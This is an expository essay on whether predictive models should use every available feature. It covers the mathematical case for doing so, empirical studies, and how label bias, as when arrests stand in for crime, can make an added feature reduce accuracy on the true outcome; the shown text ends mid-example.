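# Using all available data in prediction, and when leaving a feature out is more accurate

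## The argument for using all available data

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something not yet known about it. Lenders use such models to estimate whether a borrower will default, hospitals to estimate which patients will need the most care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A common view is that a model should include every available fact, because a useful fact will improve the estimate and a useless one will do no harm. A sound mathematical argument supports this view, but one of its conditions fails in many of the settings where people use predictive models.

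### Features, true outcomes and proxies

Suppose we want to predict whether it will rain tomorrow. The barometer reading, the season and the day of the week are *features*, pieces of information about a case (here, a day) that a model can use to predict. Whether it rains is the *true outcome*, written Y. To build the model, we take a record of the features and outcomes of past days and run a training procedure that searches for the rule with the smallest errors on that record.

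Now suppose the town has no rain gauge, and the only record is a shopkeeper's diary of whether passers-by carried umbrellas. The diary entry is a *proxy* (written Y′), a recorded outcome that the model trains on in place of the true one. If people sometimes forget their umbrellas at random, the proxy is just noisy. But if office workers carry umbrellas every weekday out of habit, the gap between umbrellas and rain depends on the day of the week. Systematic error of this kind, where the gap between the proxy and the true outcome depends on the features, is called *label bias* (a "label" is the outcome a model trains on). A model that uses the day of the week will predict umbrellas better than one that does not, but it will predict rain worse, because it will forecast more rain on weekdays even though they are no wetter than weekends.

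Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, describe label bias as present in virtually all real uses of predictive algorithms. That is a strong claim, but their main examples are major uses. Courts want to predict future crime but have records of arrests, and health systems want to predict illness but have records of spending.

### The kitchen-sink view

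The *kitchen-sink approach* is to give the model every available feature and rely on the training procedure to select the ones that matter. As Zanger-Tishler and colleagues summarise the argument before criticising it, an added feature improves the predictions if it carries information about the outcome, and otherwise the procedure discards it and nothing is lost. Nyarko paraphrased the view more bluntly as "It can't hurt, right?" in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024).

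Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania who has built forecasting tools for parole and probation agencies, frankly defends this view in criminal justice. Simply Statistics' *Statistical Crime Fighter* (2012) quotes him as saying he would use "sun spots or shoe size or the size of the wristband" if he could, because an algorithm with enough predictors "finds things that you wouldn't anticipate". Parole officers in Philadelphia were surprised to learn that the offence behind a person's current sentence, whether murder or simple drug possession, did not predict later violence, and that the age at which the person first committed a crime predicted it far better.

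Berk's *Algorithmic criminology* (2013) argues that researchers need not be selective about predictors and that "'Kitchen sink' specifications are fine". Berk bases this on the method he favours, the random forest. It grows several hundred decision trees, each on a random sample of the cases, considers only a few randomly chosen predictors at each split, and takes a vote of the trees. Since many of these random choices leave out the strongest predictors, the trees can use weaker ones that the strongest would otherwise mask. The method also works with more predictors than cases, which ordinary regression does not allow.

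The discarding is easier to see in backward stepwise regression, an older and clumsier procedure that Berk (2021) uses as an illustration in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*. The analyst specifies the largest model, and the computer does all the discarding. It tries removing each feature in turn, measures how much the fit worsens, and drops the one whose removal worsens it least. It repeats this until any further removal would worsen the fit too much.

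In Berk's parole work, the long list of features included a useful one that earlier parole instruments had largely neglected and a respected one that turned out to be redundant. The outcome was arrest within two years of release, sorted into violent, non-violent and none, so accuracy here means accuracy at forecasting arrests. Berk measured the importance of each feature by shuffling its values among the inmates and recording the loss of accuracy. For violent crime, shuffling the number of misconduct charges in prison reduced accuracy by about four percentage points, the largest loss for any feature, and behaviour in prison looked more important than prior record. Berk suggests that earlier instruments may have neglected misconduct because it seemed to be an indicator of trouble rather than a "real" cause of it. The LSI-R, a widely used risk inventory, added nothing once the other features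 were included.

The statistician Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, had already argued for using more features in general. Breiman (2001) wrote, "The more predictor variables, the more information", and recommended creating new features from the existing ones. Textbooks had for decades told analysts to do the opposite and reduce a long list of features to a few before fitting a model. Adding products up to the fourth degree turns thirty variables into about 40,000 features. In a competition to read handwritten digits, one method that used many thousands of small geometric features misread 0.7 per cent of the test images, close to the limit of human accuracy.

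*The Rise of Big Data*, a 2013 article that Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger drew from their book, brought the idea to a general readership. Its slogan, "n = all", means collecting data on every case instead of a sample, but its account of fire prevention in New York is about adding features. The city received 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings and had 200 inspectors. Analysts in the mayor's office took a database of all 900,000 buildings, added records from 19 agencies on tax liens, utility use, rodent complaints and much else, and compared the result with five years of fires. Unexpectedly, buildings with permits for exterior brickwork had a lower risk of severe fire. Inspectors had been issuing vacate orders on 13 per cent of their visits, and with the new ranking the figure rose to 70 per cent. The increase is large, but it is indirect evidence, because a vacate order is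 an inspector's decision and not a fire averted.

Brickwork permits do not prevent fires, but defenders of using all available data do not see that as an objection to using them in predictions. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger write that big data is about "what, not why". Berk's version is more technical. He supposes only that each case is a random draw from some joint distribution of variables, and that researchers choose which variable to call the outcome, and which to call predictors, according to what interests them. Age and prior arrests then locate a case as longitude and latitude locate a point on a map, and the forecast is whatever usually happens at that location. "There's no predetermined model," he told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues attribute the same point to the economist Charles Manski, who has defended the use of race in clinical predictions: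 a feature can be important for prediction without any causal link to the outcome. This much is correct, since a falling barometer helps predict rain without causing it.

### Why more information cannot raise the error

The mathematics behind "it can't hurt" takes two steps. Measure error by *mean squared error*, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. Take all the cases that share the same values x of some features X, and suppose a model announces the same number c for each of them. Their average squared error is

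E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)².

The variance does not depend on c, and the squared term is zero when c equals the conditional mean, the average outcome among those cases. The best prediction from X is therefore the conditional mean E[Y | X], and the remaining error, averaged over all cases, is E[Var(Y | X)]. When the outcome is yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, the conditional mean is the probability of a yes.

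Now let Z be a further feature whose use is in dispute. The *full model* uses X and Z, and the *reduced model* uses X alone. By the law of total variance,

E[Var(Y | X)] = E[Var(Y | X, Z)] + E[Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X)].

The left side is the reduced model's lowest possible error, and the first term on the right is the full model's. The last term measures how much the full model's best predictions vary among cases with the same X. Because a variance cannot be negative, the full model's lowest possible error cannot exceed the reduced model's. The two are equal only if Z never changes the best prediction once X is fixed.

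*The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) gives the example of a sunny district where it rains on 20 per cent of days. The chance of rain is 95 per cent after the barometer has fallen and 15 per cent otherwise, so the barometer must fall on one day in sixteen. The table applies these rates to 640 days and adds a useless feature, whether the date is odd or even.

| Features used | Days in each group (wet days) | Best prediction of rain | Mean squared error |
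|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 (128) | 20% | 0.1600 |
| Date | odd: 320 (64); even: 320 (64) | 20%; 20% | 0.1600 |
| Barometer | fallen: 40 (38); not fallen: 600 (90) | 95%; 15% | 0.1225 |
| Barometer and date | fallen: 20 (19) odd, 20 (19) even; not fallen: 300 (45) odd, 300 (45) even | 95%; 15%, whatever the date | 0.1225 |

The date splits the record into two halves with the same share of rain, so the best prediction remains 20 per cent. Using the barometer reduces the mean squared error by 0.0375, which equals the variance of the barometer-based predictions around 20 per cent. The root mean squared error (RMSE) falls from 0.40 to 0.35. Adding the date to the barometer reading does not change the predictions or their error.

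A feature is useless only if it adds nothing to the other features. One that looks useless by itself can still improve predictions in combination with another, which is one reason to leave the pruning to a procedure that can test combinations.

### The principle of total evidence and Good's theorem

Philosophers arrived at the same advice from a different problem. In 1950 Rudolf Carnap set out the principle of total evidence, that one should take account of all the relevant evidence one has when judging how probable a hypothesis is. A. J. Ayer argued in 1957 that this principle has no defence if a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a bet on a racehorse named Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey will ride differs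 from the probability given that fact and many others, but both are correct relative to their evidence. Ayer asked why, in that case, everyone would rather bet on the probability based on more evidence.

In a 1967 reply, I. J. Good proved that making a free observation before choosing among several acts never lowers the expected utility of the choice. It raises the expected utility whenever the observation might change which act is best.

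Schurz works this through for the rain example. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. Without the barometer, the expected value of carrying it is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so it is better to leave it at home. After a fall in the barometer, the expected value is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8, and without a fall it is −0.4. Someone who checks the barometer first will carry the umbrella one day in sixteen and can expect 2.8/16, or 0.175, per day, compared with 0 for someone who doesn't check.

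The general proof is hardly longer. Let the possible acts be A₁, A₂ and so on, the hypotheses Hᵢ, the possible results of the observation Eₖ, and let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. Define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ,

the part of the expected utility of act j that comes from the situations in which the result is k. A person who chooses now must pick one act for all results, and gets maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). A person who looks first can pick the best act for each result, and gets Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). The latter sum is at least as large, because under every result the act chosen for it does at least as well as any single act chosen in advance. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this with tax policy. If a government may give each American state the tax regime that maximises income there, total income will be at least as high as under any one regime for the whole country.

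If the "acts" are numerical predictions and the utility is minus the squared error, Good's inequality becomes the total-variance result. Schurz points out that the inequality holds for every utility function and every way of scoring a prediction, not just squared error.

Good's theorem is about evidence one might collect, so it did not directly answer Ayer's question about Carnap's principle, which concerns evidence one already has. Good responded by treating existing evidence as a record and the act of consulting it as an observation. A column already in a database fits that description well. Good was not the first to reach the result. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954.

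The proof has its own assumptions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must cost nothing. The person must be certain that they will revise their probabilities correctly in light of the result and then choose the best act. Looking must also not alter the facts on which success depends. Skyrms illustrates the last point with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it beforehand to check that it is dry.

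Some philosophers dispute how widely the theorem applies. Bradley and Steele showed in *Can free evidence be bad* (2016) that it does not extend to people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as a single probability. Skyrms showed that it fails under evidential decision theory, in which an act's value depends partly on what it indicates about how the world already is. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds everyday cases, such as a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and would rather not find out first who the villain is. These objections matter little to a statistician who adds a column to a model, because observing a feature does not change the outcome being predicted.

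### Information about sex or age

Carnap's principle seems to conflict with rules that require employers to ignore sex, race or age even when these are statistically informative. Schurz gives the example of a woodworking factory hiring for a job that requires great physical strength. Men are stronger on average, so if the factory counts sex as evidence, a very strong woman has a lower chance of getting the job than her strength warrants. A man applying to work at a nursery school may face the same problem.

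His solution is to collect better evidence. The factory should test the applicants' strength, along with their reliability and whatever else directly causes good work. Among applicants of equal strength, sex then carries no further information:

P(qualification | strength and sex) = P(qualification | strength).

Causal modellers say that the direct cause *screens off* the indirect one. Sex becomes irrelevant evidence, so the employer can drop it without violating the principle. This holds only if the employer accurately measures all or nearly all of the direct causes.

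Schurz considers several objections. One is that someone who favours affirmative action wants different things from a hiring decision. He replies that this changes the utilities, but the theorem still holds. He finds it hardest to answer the objection that employers often cannot measure the direct causes well. In that case, following the principle does mean using sex or age, which raises the average qualification of the people hired, but in some pairs the less competent candidate wins. He argues that drawing lots would usually lower the average and produce more such pairs, so the solution is again to get more information about the properties that matter.

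The reasoning is good, but Schurz assumes that the employer's statistics are accurate. Suppose the factory records supervisors' ratings instead of actual performance, and supervisors rate women lower for the same work. Sex would then predict the rating even among workers of equal strength and reliability, so adding data on the direct causes of good work would not remove the correlation. A model that used every feature would reproduce the supervisors' error.

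### What the argument assumes

The argument for using every feature depends on having ample data. The total-variance result compares exact conditional means, which nobody knows. A real model estimates them from limited data, and when the dataset is small, adding a useless feature makes its predictions somewhat less accurate. Berk lists large samples among his methods' requirements.

The cases a model is used to predict must come from the same process as the cases it was trained on. Breiman calls this the one assumption in the theory of algorithmic prediction, and Berk writes that without it, no forecast has a formal justification. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger's own article includes a likely example of this failure. Google ranked 50 million search terms by how well they tracked past influenza in the United States and kept the best 45. The system seems to have overestimated the number of cases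 in December 2012, and the article cites the way people's searches constantly change as an explanation.

The derivation above assumes that the models are trained on the true outcome, Y. If they are trained on a proxy, Y′, every step still holds, but the derivation then shows only that the full model predicts the proxy at least as well as the reduced model does, not that it predicts Y at least as well. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the result does extend to Y when the proxy differs from Y only by independent random noise, because such noise does not change how the average outcome varies with the features. This guarantee no longer holds when the proxy has label bias.

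Good's theorem doesn't apply here either, because it assumes someone who works out the probability of the thing they care about. A careful reader of the shopkeeper's diary would want to know the day of the week, in order to discount the weekday umbrellas. A model trained on the diary doesn't make this correction, so it gives the chance of umbrellas as if it were the chance of rain.

Berk accepts that such errors occur. He writes that a record of past offences can include arrests motivated by racial animus, and that police may overcharge a suspect to give prosecutors leverage in plea bargaining. These errors all carry forward into the training data. He calls the algorithm itself "faultless" and argues that remedies should go wherever they can be most effective. For now, he thinks that is unlikely to be the algorithm, and more likely to be the handling of the data before it or the decisions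 and actions after it. The error does start in the records, but how much of it reaches the predictions still depends on the choice of features. For example, even if office workers carry many umbrellas, the umbrella model cannot forecast wetter weekdays without the day of the week as a feature.

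## Tests of using every feature when the recorded outcome is taken as correct

If we accept the recorded outcome as correct, we can test the use of every feature by training one model on all of them and another on a selection, then comparing the two on cases that neither was trained on. In a comparison covering 16 tasks, most of them with plentiful data, the full model predicted better even when the new cases came from a different population. The results are less favourable with less data. Useless features have made some models less accurate, and in one well-known competition, a model with thousands of features predicted little better than one with four.

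### Causal features in new populations

Models usually become less accurate outside the population they were trained on. Many machine-learning researchers have hoped to limit this loss by using only features that cause the outcome. A correlation between marital status and income might hold in one region and not in another, but a cause should have much the same effect in both. A theorem supports this hope. If all the direct causes of the outcome are available, and their effect on it stays fixed while the features may shift by any amount, a model based on those causes has the lowest worst-case error.

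Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted each task's features by reading social and medical research and consulting a medical practitioner. A feature counted as *causal* only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the outcome was unlikely to affect it. A wider *arguably causal* set added features whose effect on the outcome was plausible but uncertain, and features that both affected the outcome and were affected by it. Five tasks also had *anti-causal* features, which are effects of the outcome.

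The diabetes task, for example, had 25 features. Four were causal (sex, education, marital status and past smoking), and 13 more, such as obesity and diet, were arguably causal. Six were anti-causal, including high blood pressure and health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to get because of the cost of treatment.

Each task had a new *domain*, a population left out of the training data. The table shows four of them. Its last column gives the approximate range of accuracy in the new domain across the feature sets and a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. The full feature set is at the top of each range.

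| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | New domain | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 23 | 15 | 4 | New England | about 60% to 80% |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | People without a high-school diploma | about 95% to 96% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 25 | 17 | 4 | Other racial groups | about 82.5% to 83.5% |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | Medicare patients | about 87% to 89% |

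For the main comparison, Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models. Some were boosted trees, which add small decision trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. Others were neural networks of several kinds, or used methods designed to handle a change of population. For each method and feature set, they picked the model that did best on held-out cases from the training domain, without using data from the new domain.

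In all 16 tasks, within the margin of statistical error, the full feature set gave the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the causal set. In seven tasks, the causal features were so weak that the models using them essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Accuracy fell significantly less between the training domain and the new one with all features in seven tasks. It fell less with causal features only for deaths in hospital, where the causal model made the same prediction for every patient.

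Adding anti-causal features (effects of the outcome) to the causal features raised accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This held even though anti-causal features alone predicted no better than the baseline in the training domain and, in two of the tasks, predicted very poorly in the new domain.

The benefit of using every feature was large for income but about one percentage point for diabetes, where predicting "no" for everyone is already right more than 80% of the time. Nastl and Hardt found that their conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome.

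Nastl and Hardt had to use judgement to classify the features, so they checked whether a single misclassification could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time and added single features to the arguably causal set. In 14 of the tasks they also tried 500 random subsets of the features. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which used data from the online tutoring tool ASSISTments to predict whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. All the winning subsets lacked the feature that recorded which skill was being tested, such as rounding, and the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones. Including a feature can therefore reduce accuracy even when the recorded outcome is correct, if the feature's values shift enough. But this exception does not support using only causal features, because the tested skill is one of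 the clearest causes in the study.

Nastl and Hardt offer a partial explanation for why non-causal features remained useful in new domains. If two populations differ only in how common each combination of features is, the chance of the outcome for a given combination is the same in both, and so is the best prediction. A feature that does not cause the outcome can still carry stable information about a person's circumstances. In the sepsis task, accuracy in the new domain fell when the researchers removed the identity of the hospital, perhaps because hospitals serve populations with different risks. In simulations, causal features gave better predictions only when the shift was large and affected the anti-causal features alone. The theorem about worst-case error is still correct, but ordinary changes of population seem to be far from the worst case.

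### Overfitting and regularisation

Most of these tasks had tens of thousands of cases or more. With fewer cases, it is less safe to assume that a training procedure will discard useless features. A useless feature has no correlation with the outcome in the whole population, but will have some by chance in a small sample. With 200 cases and 1,000 useless features, an average of four or five features will have a correlation with the outcome stronger than 0.2, positive or negative. *Overfitting* means fitting such chance patterns, which improves accuracy on the training cases and reduces it on new ones.

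For ordinary least-squares regression, the cost has a simple formula. Suppose the model has k coefficients and n training cases, its form is correct, and outcomes vary randomly around their conditional mean with variance σ². The expected mean squared error is

training cases: σ²(1 − k/n)

new outcomes for cases with the same features: σ²(1 + k/n).

Each useless feature adds a coefficient, which lowers the model's error by σ²/n on the training cases and raises it by σ²/n on new ones. With 200 cases and 50 coefficients, the training error is 25 per cent below σ² and the error on new outcomes is 25 per cent above it. With 20,000 cases, both gaps shrink to 0.25 per cent. Even a feature with some predictive value is worth adding to such a model only if it reduces the error by more than σ²/n.

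*Regularisation* reduces overfitting by adding a penalty for complexity. The lasso, a common form, chooses the coefficients bⱼ to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for case i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso does discard features. However, it also shrinks the coefficients of useful features, and in a small sample a weak real effect can look the same as a chance one. Analysts usually set λ by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly fit the model to part of the data and measure its error on the rest. That choice also depends on the limited data, so regularisation makes useless features less costly but not free.

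### Experiments with useless features

How well a model ignores useless features depends on its type. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports experiments that removed features from real datasets, starting with the least important, or added useless ones. Boosted trees trained only on the least important fifth of the original features had very low accuracy, which suggests that many of those features were close to useless. Removing features narrowed the accuracy gap between plain neural networks and tree ensembles, and adding useless ones widened it.

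A decision tree splits the cases on one feature at a time, so it can ignore a feature by never splitting on it. A plain neural network begins by mixing all the features into weighted sums, so it must learn from the data which weights should be near zero. *Back To The Roots* (2023), a physics study that tested trees with ten added features of random noise, explains the difference in terms of rotation, which replaces the features with mixtures of one another. After a rotation, a neural network should do about as well as before, but trees should do much worse, because their advantage depends on keeping informative and useless features separate.

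*A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) extended the test to datasets larger than the earlier limit of 10,000 cases and found that plain networks still overfitted to noise columns more than boosted trees did. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, was less affected by the noise. One possible reason is that its attention mechanism computes how much weight to give each column and may give little to noise.

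Newer *tabular foundation models* use the same mechanism. One of the best known, TabPFN, is a transformer pretrained on many synthetic datasets. It takes a new table as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. *TabPFN* (2022) reports that adding useless features (columns of shuffled values) reduced the first version's accuracy more than it reduced that of LightGBM, a boosted-tree method. The developers suggested putting more useless features into the synthetic training data. In the same paper, a plain neural network became more accurate after the researchers removed the least informative 20 per cent of features.

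More recent results are better. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) widened a table from 4 columns to 512 while keeping only two informative ones. TabPFN's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, stayed high and stable, and its attention stayed concentrated on the informative columns. This is good evidence that a model can learn to ignore pure noise, but the test was easy because the noise was unrelated to everything else and two columns held all the useful information. Real tables often have many weak and overlapping signals. *Robustness is Important* (2025) also found that TabPFN's predictions still moved under changes that were irrelevant to the task, despite a design meant to make the order of rows and columns immaterial.

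### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition, tested how much a very large set of features could add to predictive accuracy when the number of cases was modest. It used data from a study that interviewed families of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Entrants received thousands of features from the first nine years and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the study covered more than 4,200 families and that the organisers received 160 final submissions.

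The usual measure of success was R², which is one minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the mean squared error from predicting the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best R² was only about 0.2 for several of the outcomes. The best entries did only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables that an expert in the field had chosen.

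Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, extended the exercise to 484 outcomes. They used data on 2,121 families and had more than 15,000 features, or about seven per family. They removed features with very rare values, because chance correlations with these tended to make the models worse, and each model used between 1 and 50 of the remaining features. They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome and compared the best one with a regression on a single, automatically chosen feature.

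The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over the one-feature regression was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the one-feature regression did better than the selected model. The procedure could have selected that regression by discarding all the features but one, but chance variation in a small sample led it to choose a different model.

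A few features may be enough to predict a teenager's height. Sex alone gave an R² of 0.33. When Cantrell and colleagues added height percentile at age 9, the R² rose to 0.62, the same as for the winning model.

Researchers disagree about why the other outcomes were so hard to predict. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists several possibilities, including gaps in the understanding of child development, inherently unpredictable outcomes, and samples too small for machine learning. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) distinguishes *irreducible error*, which would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available features, from *learning error*, which comes from failing to find that prediction. To investigate both, 16 researchers conducted 114 interviews with members of 40 families in the study.

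Adding more cases reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Adding a feature can reduce irreducible error, but only if the feature carries new information, and it may increase learning error. Events between ages 9 and 15 were not in the data, so no selection from the existing columns could recover them. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Sivak and colleagues in which data from a small survey gave better predictions of births and adoptions than a much larger government register did, mainly because the survey included questions about people's intentions to have children.

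### Errors shared by training and test records

All these experiments score the models against the recorded outcome. If that outcome has label bias and the test records contain the same bias, reproducing it will improve a model's score.

Testing in a new population does not solve this problem if the error is present there too. In Nastl and Hardt's diabetes task, the outcome is a diagnosis, and health insurance is one of the features. Suppose that insured people are more likely to be diagnosed than equally ill people without insurance. Insurance would then help predict diagnoses in any population with that pattern, even if it did not help identify people with the disease.

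Nastl and Hardt also describe a case, not from their experiments, in which the records were accurate but measured the wrong outcome. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues used data from 78 hospitals to identify pneumonia patients whose risk of death was low enough for them to stay safely at home. Hospital policy was to admit pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. The data therefore recorded deaths under hospital treatment, a proxy for deaths at home. A model that uses asthma as a feature will predict the recorded deaths more accurately, but its predictions will wrongly favor sending patients with asthma home.

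## Arrests as a stand-in for crime

After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether to hold the person in jail or release them while the case proceeds, and many judges consult a risk score. The score's builders train it on new arrests or convictions as a proxy for new crimes. But two people who commit the same crimes may have different arrest records if the police patrol one person's neighbourhood more heavily. The builders therefore have to decide whether to use neighbourhood as a feature.

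### A linear model of behaviour and arrests

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues study this choice in an artificial world, where the true outcome is available because the researchers invented it. Each person in it has five numbers. Z is the level of police enforcement in the person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ are past and future criminal behaviour, and A₀ and A₁ are past and future arrests. All five have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so A₀ = 1 means an arrest record one standard deviation above the average. Four equations connect them:

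B₀ = βZ + U₀

B₁ = βZ + U₁

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + V₀

A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + V₁

The U and V terms are normally distributed random influences. The strength α is the effect of heavier policing on arrests when behaviour stays the same, β is the relationship between neighbourhood and behaviour, and γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests. The fourth strength, δ, which does not appear in the equations, is the covariance of U₀ and U₁. It measures how far people persist in behaviour that their neighbourhood does not explain. The V terms are independent of each other, so good or bad luck with the police in one period does not carry over to the next.

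Future behaviour, B₁, is the true outcome and future arrests, A₁, are the proxy. The reduced model predicts A₁ from A₀ alone, while the full model also uses Z.

### Two people with the same arrest record

Suppose neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour (β = 0), and two people have the same arrest record but only one of them lives in a heavily policed area. Where the police are more active, it takes fewer offences to build up the same record. The person from the heavily policed area has therefore probably committed fewer offences and, if behaviour persists, will probably commit fewer in future. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, because the heavy policing continues.

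An invented example shows that both things can be true at once. Of 400 people, half live in a heavily policed area and half in a lightly policed one. In each area, 100 people offend frequently and 100 occasionally. Heavy policing adds 20 percentage points to anyone's chance of arrest in a year, and offending frequently adds 30.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrest, frequent offenders | 60% | 40% |
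| Chance of arrest, occasional offenders | 30% | 10% |
| People arrested in the first year | 90 (60 frequent, 30 occasional) | 50 (40 frequent, 10 occasional) |
| Frequent offenders among those arrested | 67% | 80% |
| Expected rearrests in the second year | 45 of 90 (50%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

A model trained on rearrests will give people from the heavily policed area a score of 50 per cent, and people from the lightly policed area 34 per cent. These scores correctly forecast arrests, but they rank the two groups in the wrong order for crime, because frequent offenders are more common among the people arrested in the lightly policed area.

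In the whole population of 400, the two areas have the same share of frequent offenders. The difference appears only among people who have been arrested. A past arrest is a *collider*, a variable caused by two others, here behaviour and policing. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes, because when one cause explains much of the result, less is left for the other to explain. Any model that uses past arrests as a feature compares people with similar records, so this association affects it.

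### The model in numbers

In their own simulation, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and vary β. At β = 0 the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand, using the formulas for covariances in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' supplement:

Cov(A₀, Z) = Cov(A₁, Z) = α = 0.4

Cov(A₀, A₁) = α² + γ²δ = 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.224

Cov(A₀, B₁) = γδ = 0.16

Cov(Z, B₁) = β = 0.

Past arrests predict future arrests mostly because people remain exposed to the same policing. In the second line, that exposure contributes 0.16 of the covariance of 0.224, and people's persistent behaviour contributes only 0.064.

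Since every variable has a variance of 1, the reduced model's prediction is simply 0.224·A₀. For the full model, the usual regression formulas give

weight on A₀ = (0.224 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.064 / 0.84 ≈ 0.076

weight on Z = (0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.3104 / 0.84 ≈ 0.370.

The full model gives neighbourhood a large weight, and the weight on the arrest record falls to a third of what it was in the model without neighbourhood. This improves the prediction of arrests, lowering the mean squared error from 0.950 to 0.835.

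To find the error on behaviour, call the prediction Ŷ. Its mean squared error is 1 + Var(Ŷ) − 2Cov(Ŷ, B₁). For the reduced model, this is

1 + 0.050 − 2 × 0.224 × 0.16 ≈ 0.978.

The full model's predictions vary more, and almost none of the extra variation has anything to do with behaviour:

1 + 0.165 − 2 × 0.076 × 0.16 ≈ 1.140.

| Model | Prediction | Error on arrests | Error on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
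| Average for everyone | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Reduced, trained on arrests | 0.224·A₀ | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Full, trained on arrests | 0.076·A₀ + 0.370·Z | 0.835 | 1.140 |
| Full, trained on behaviour | 0.190·A₀ − 0.076·Z | 1.006 | 0.970 |

So the full model is the best of the four at predicting arrests but the worst at predicting behaviour. A court trying to predict crime would be more accurate if it ignored the model and assumed that every defendant posed an average risk.

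The last row gives the model we would fit if we could observe behaviour. It also uses the neighbourhood, Z, but with a negative weight, because an arrest record from a heavily policed area should count for less. Z is therefore useful for predicting future crime, but the full model trained on arrests uses it in the wrong direction. The predictions below are for two people who both have A₀ = 1, one from an area with Z = 1 and the other from an area with Z = −1.

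| | Heavily policed (Z = 1) | Lightly policed (Z = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced model | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| Full model, trained on arrests | 0.446 | −0.293 |
| Expected future behaviour | 0.114 | 0.267 |

The reduced model wrongly treats the two people as equally likely to offend, while the full model rates the person who is less likely to offend as much more likely to.

The full model would predict behaviour poorly even if its predictions were rescaled to account for the difference between arrests and behaviour. The correlation between predictions and future behaviour, which does not depend on scale, is 0.03 for the full model and 0.16 for the reduced one. A court that used the full model only to rank defendants would be ranking them by neighbourhood and would learn almost nothing about their future offending.

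Dropping Z also loses very little accuracy in this example. Without Z, the error on behaviour is 0.978. Using Z perfectly would lower it only to 0.970, whereas using Z as the arrest data suggest raises it to 1.140.

### The same arrest data with the opposite answer

All of this depends on β = 0, which the arrest records cannot confirm. The records contain Z, A₀ and A₁. In this model, the covariance of arrests with neighbourhood (0.4) and the covariance of past with future arrests (0.224) fully describe how those three variables are related. These two numbers cannot determine the model's four unknown strengths, so many combinations of strengths produce the same records.

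Suppose, for example, that policing has no direct effect on arrests (α = 0) and that neighbourhoods differ greatly in behaviour (β = 0.8), with γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.256. The covariance of arrests with neighbourhood is then βγ = 0.4, and the covariance of past with future arrests is γ²(β² + δ) = 0.25 × 0.896 = 0.224. Training would use the same data as before and produce the same two models, but adding the neighbourhood now lowers the error on behaviour from 0.849 to 0.505.

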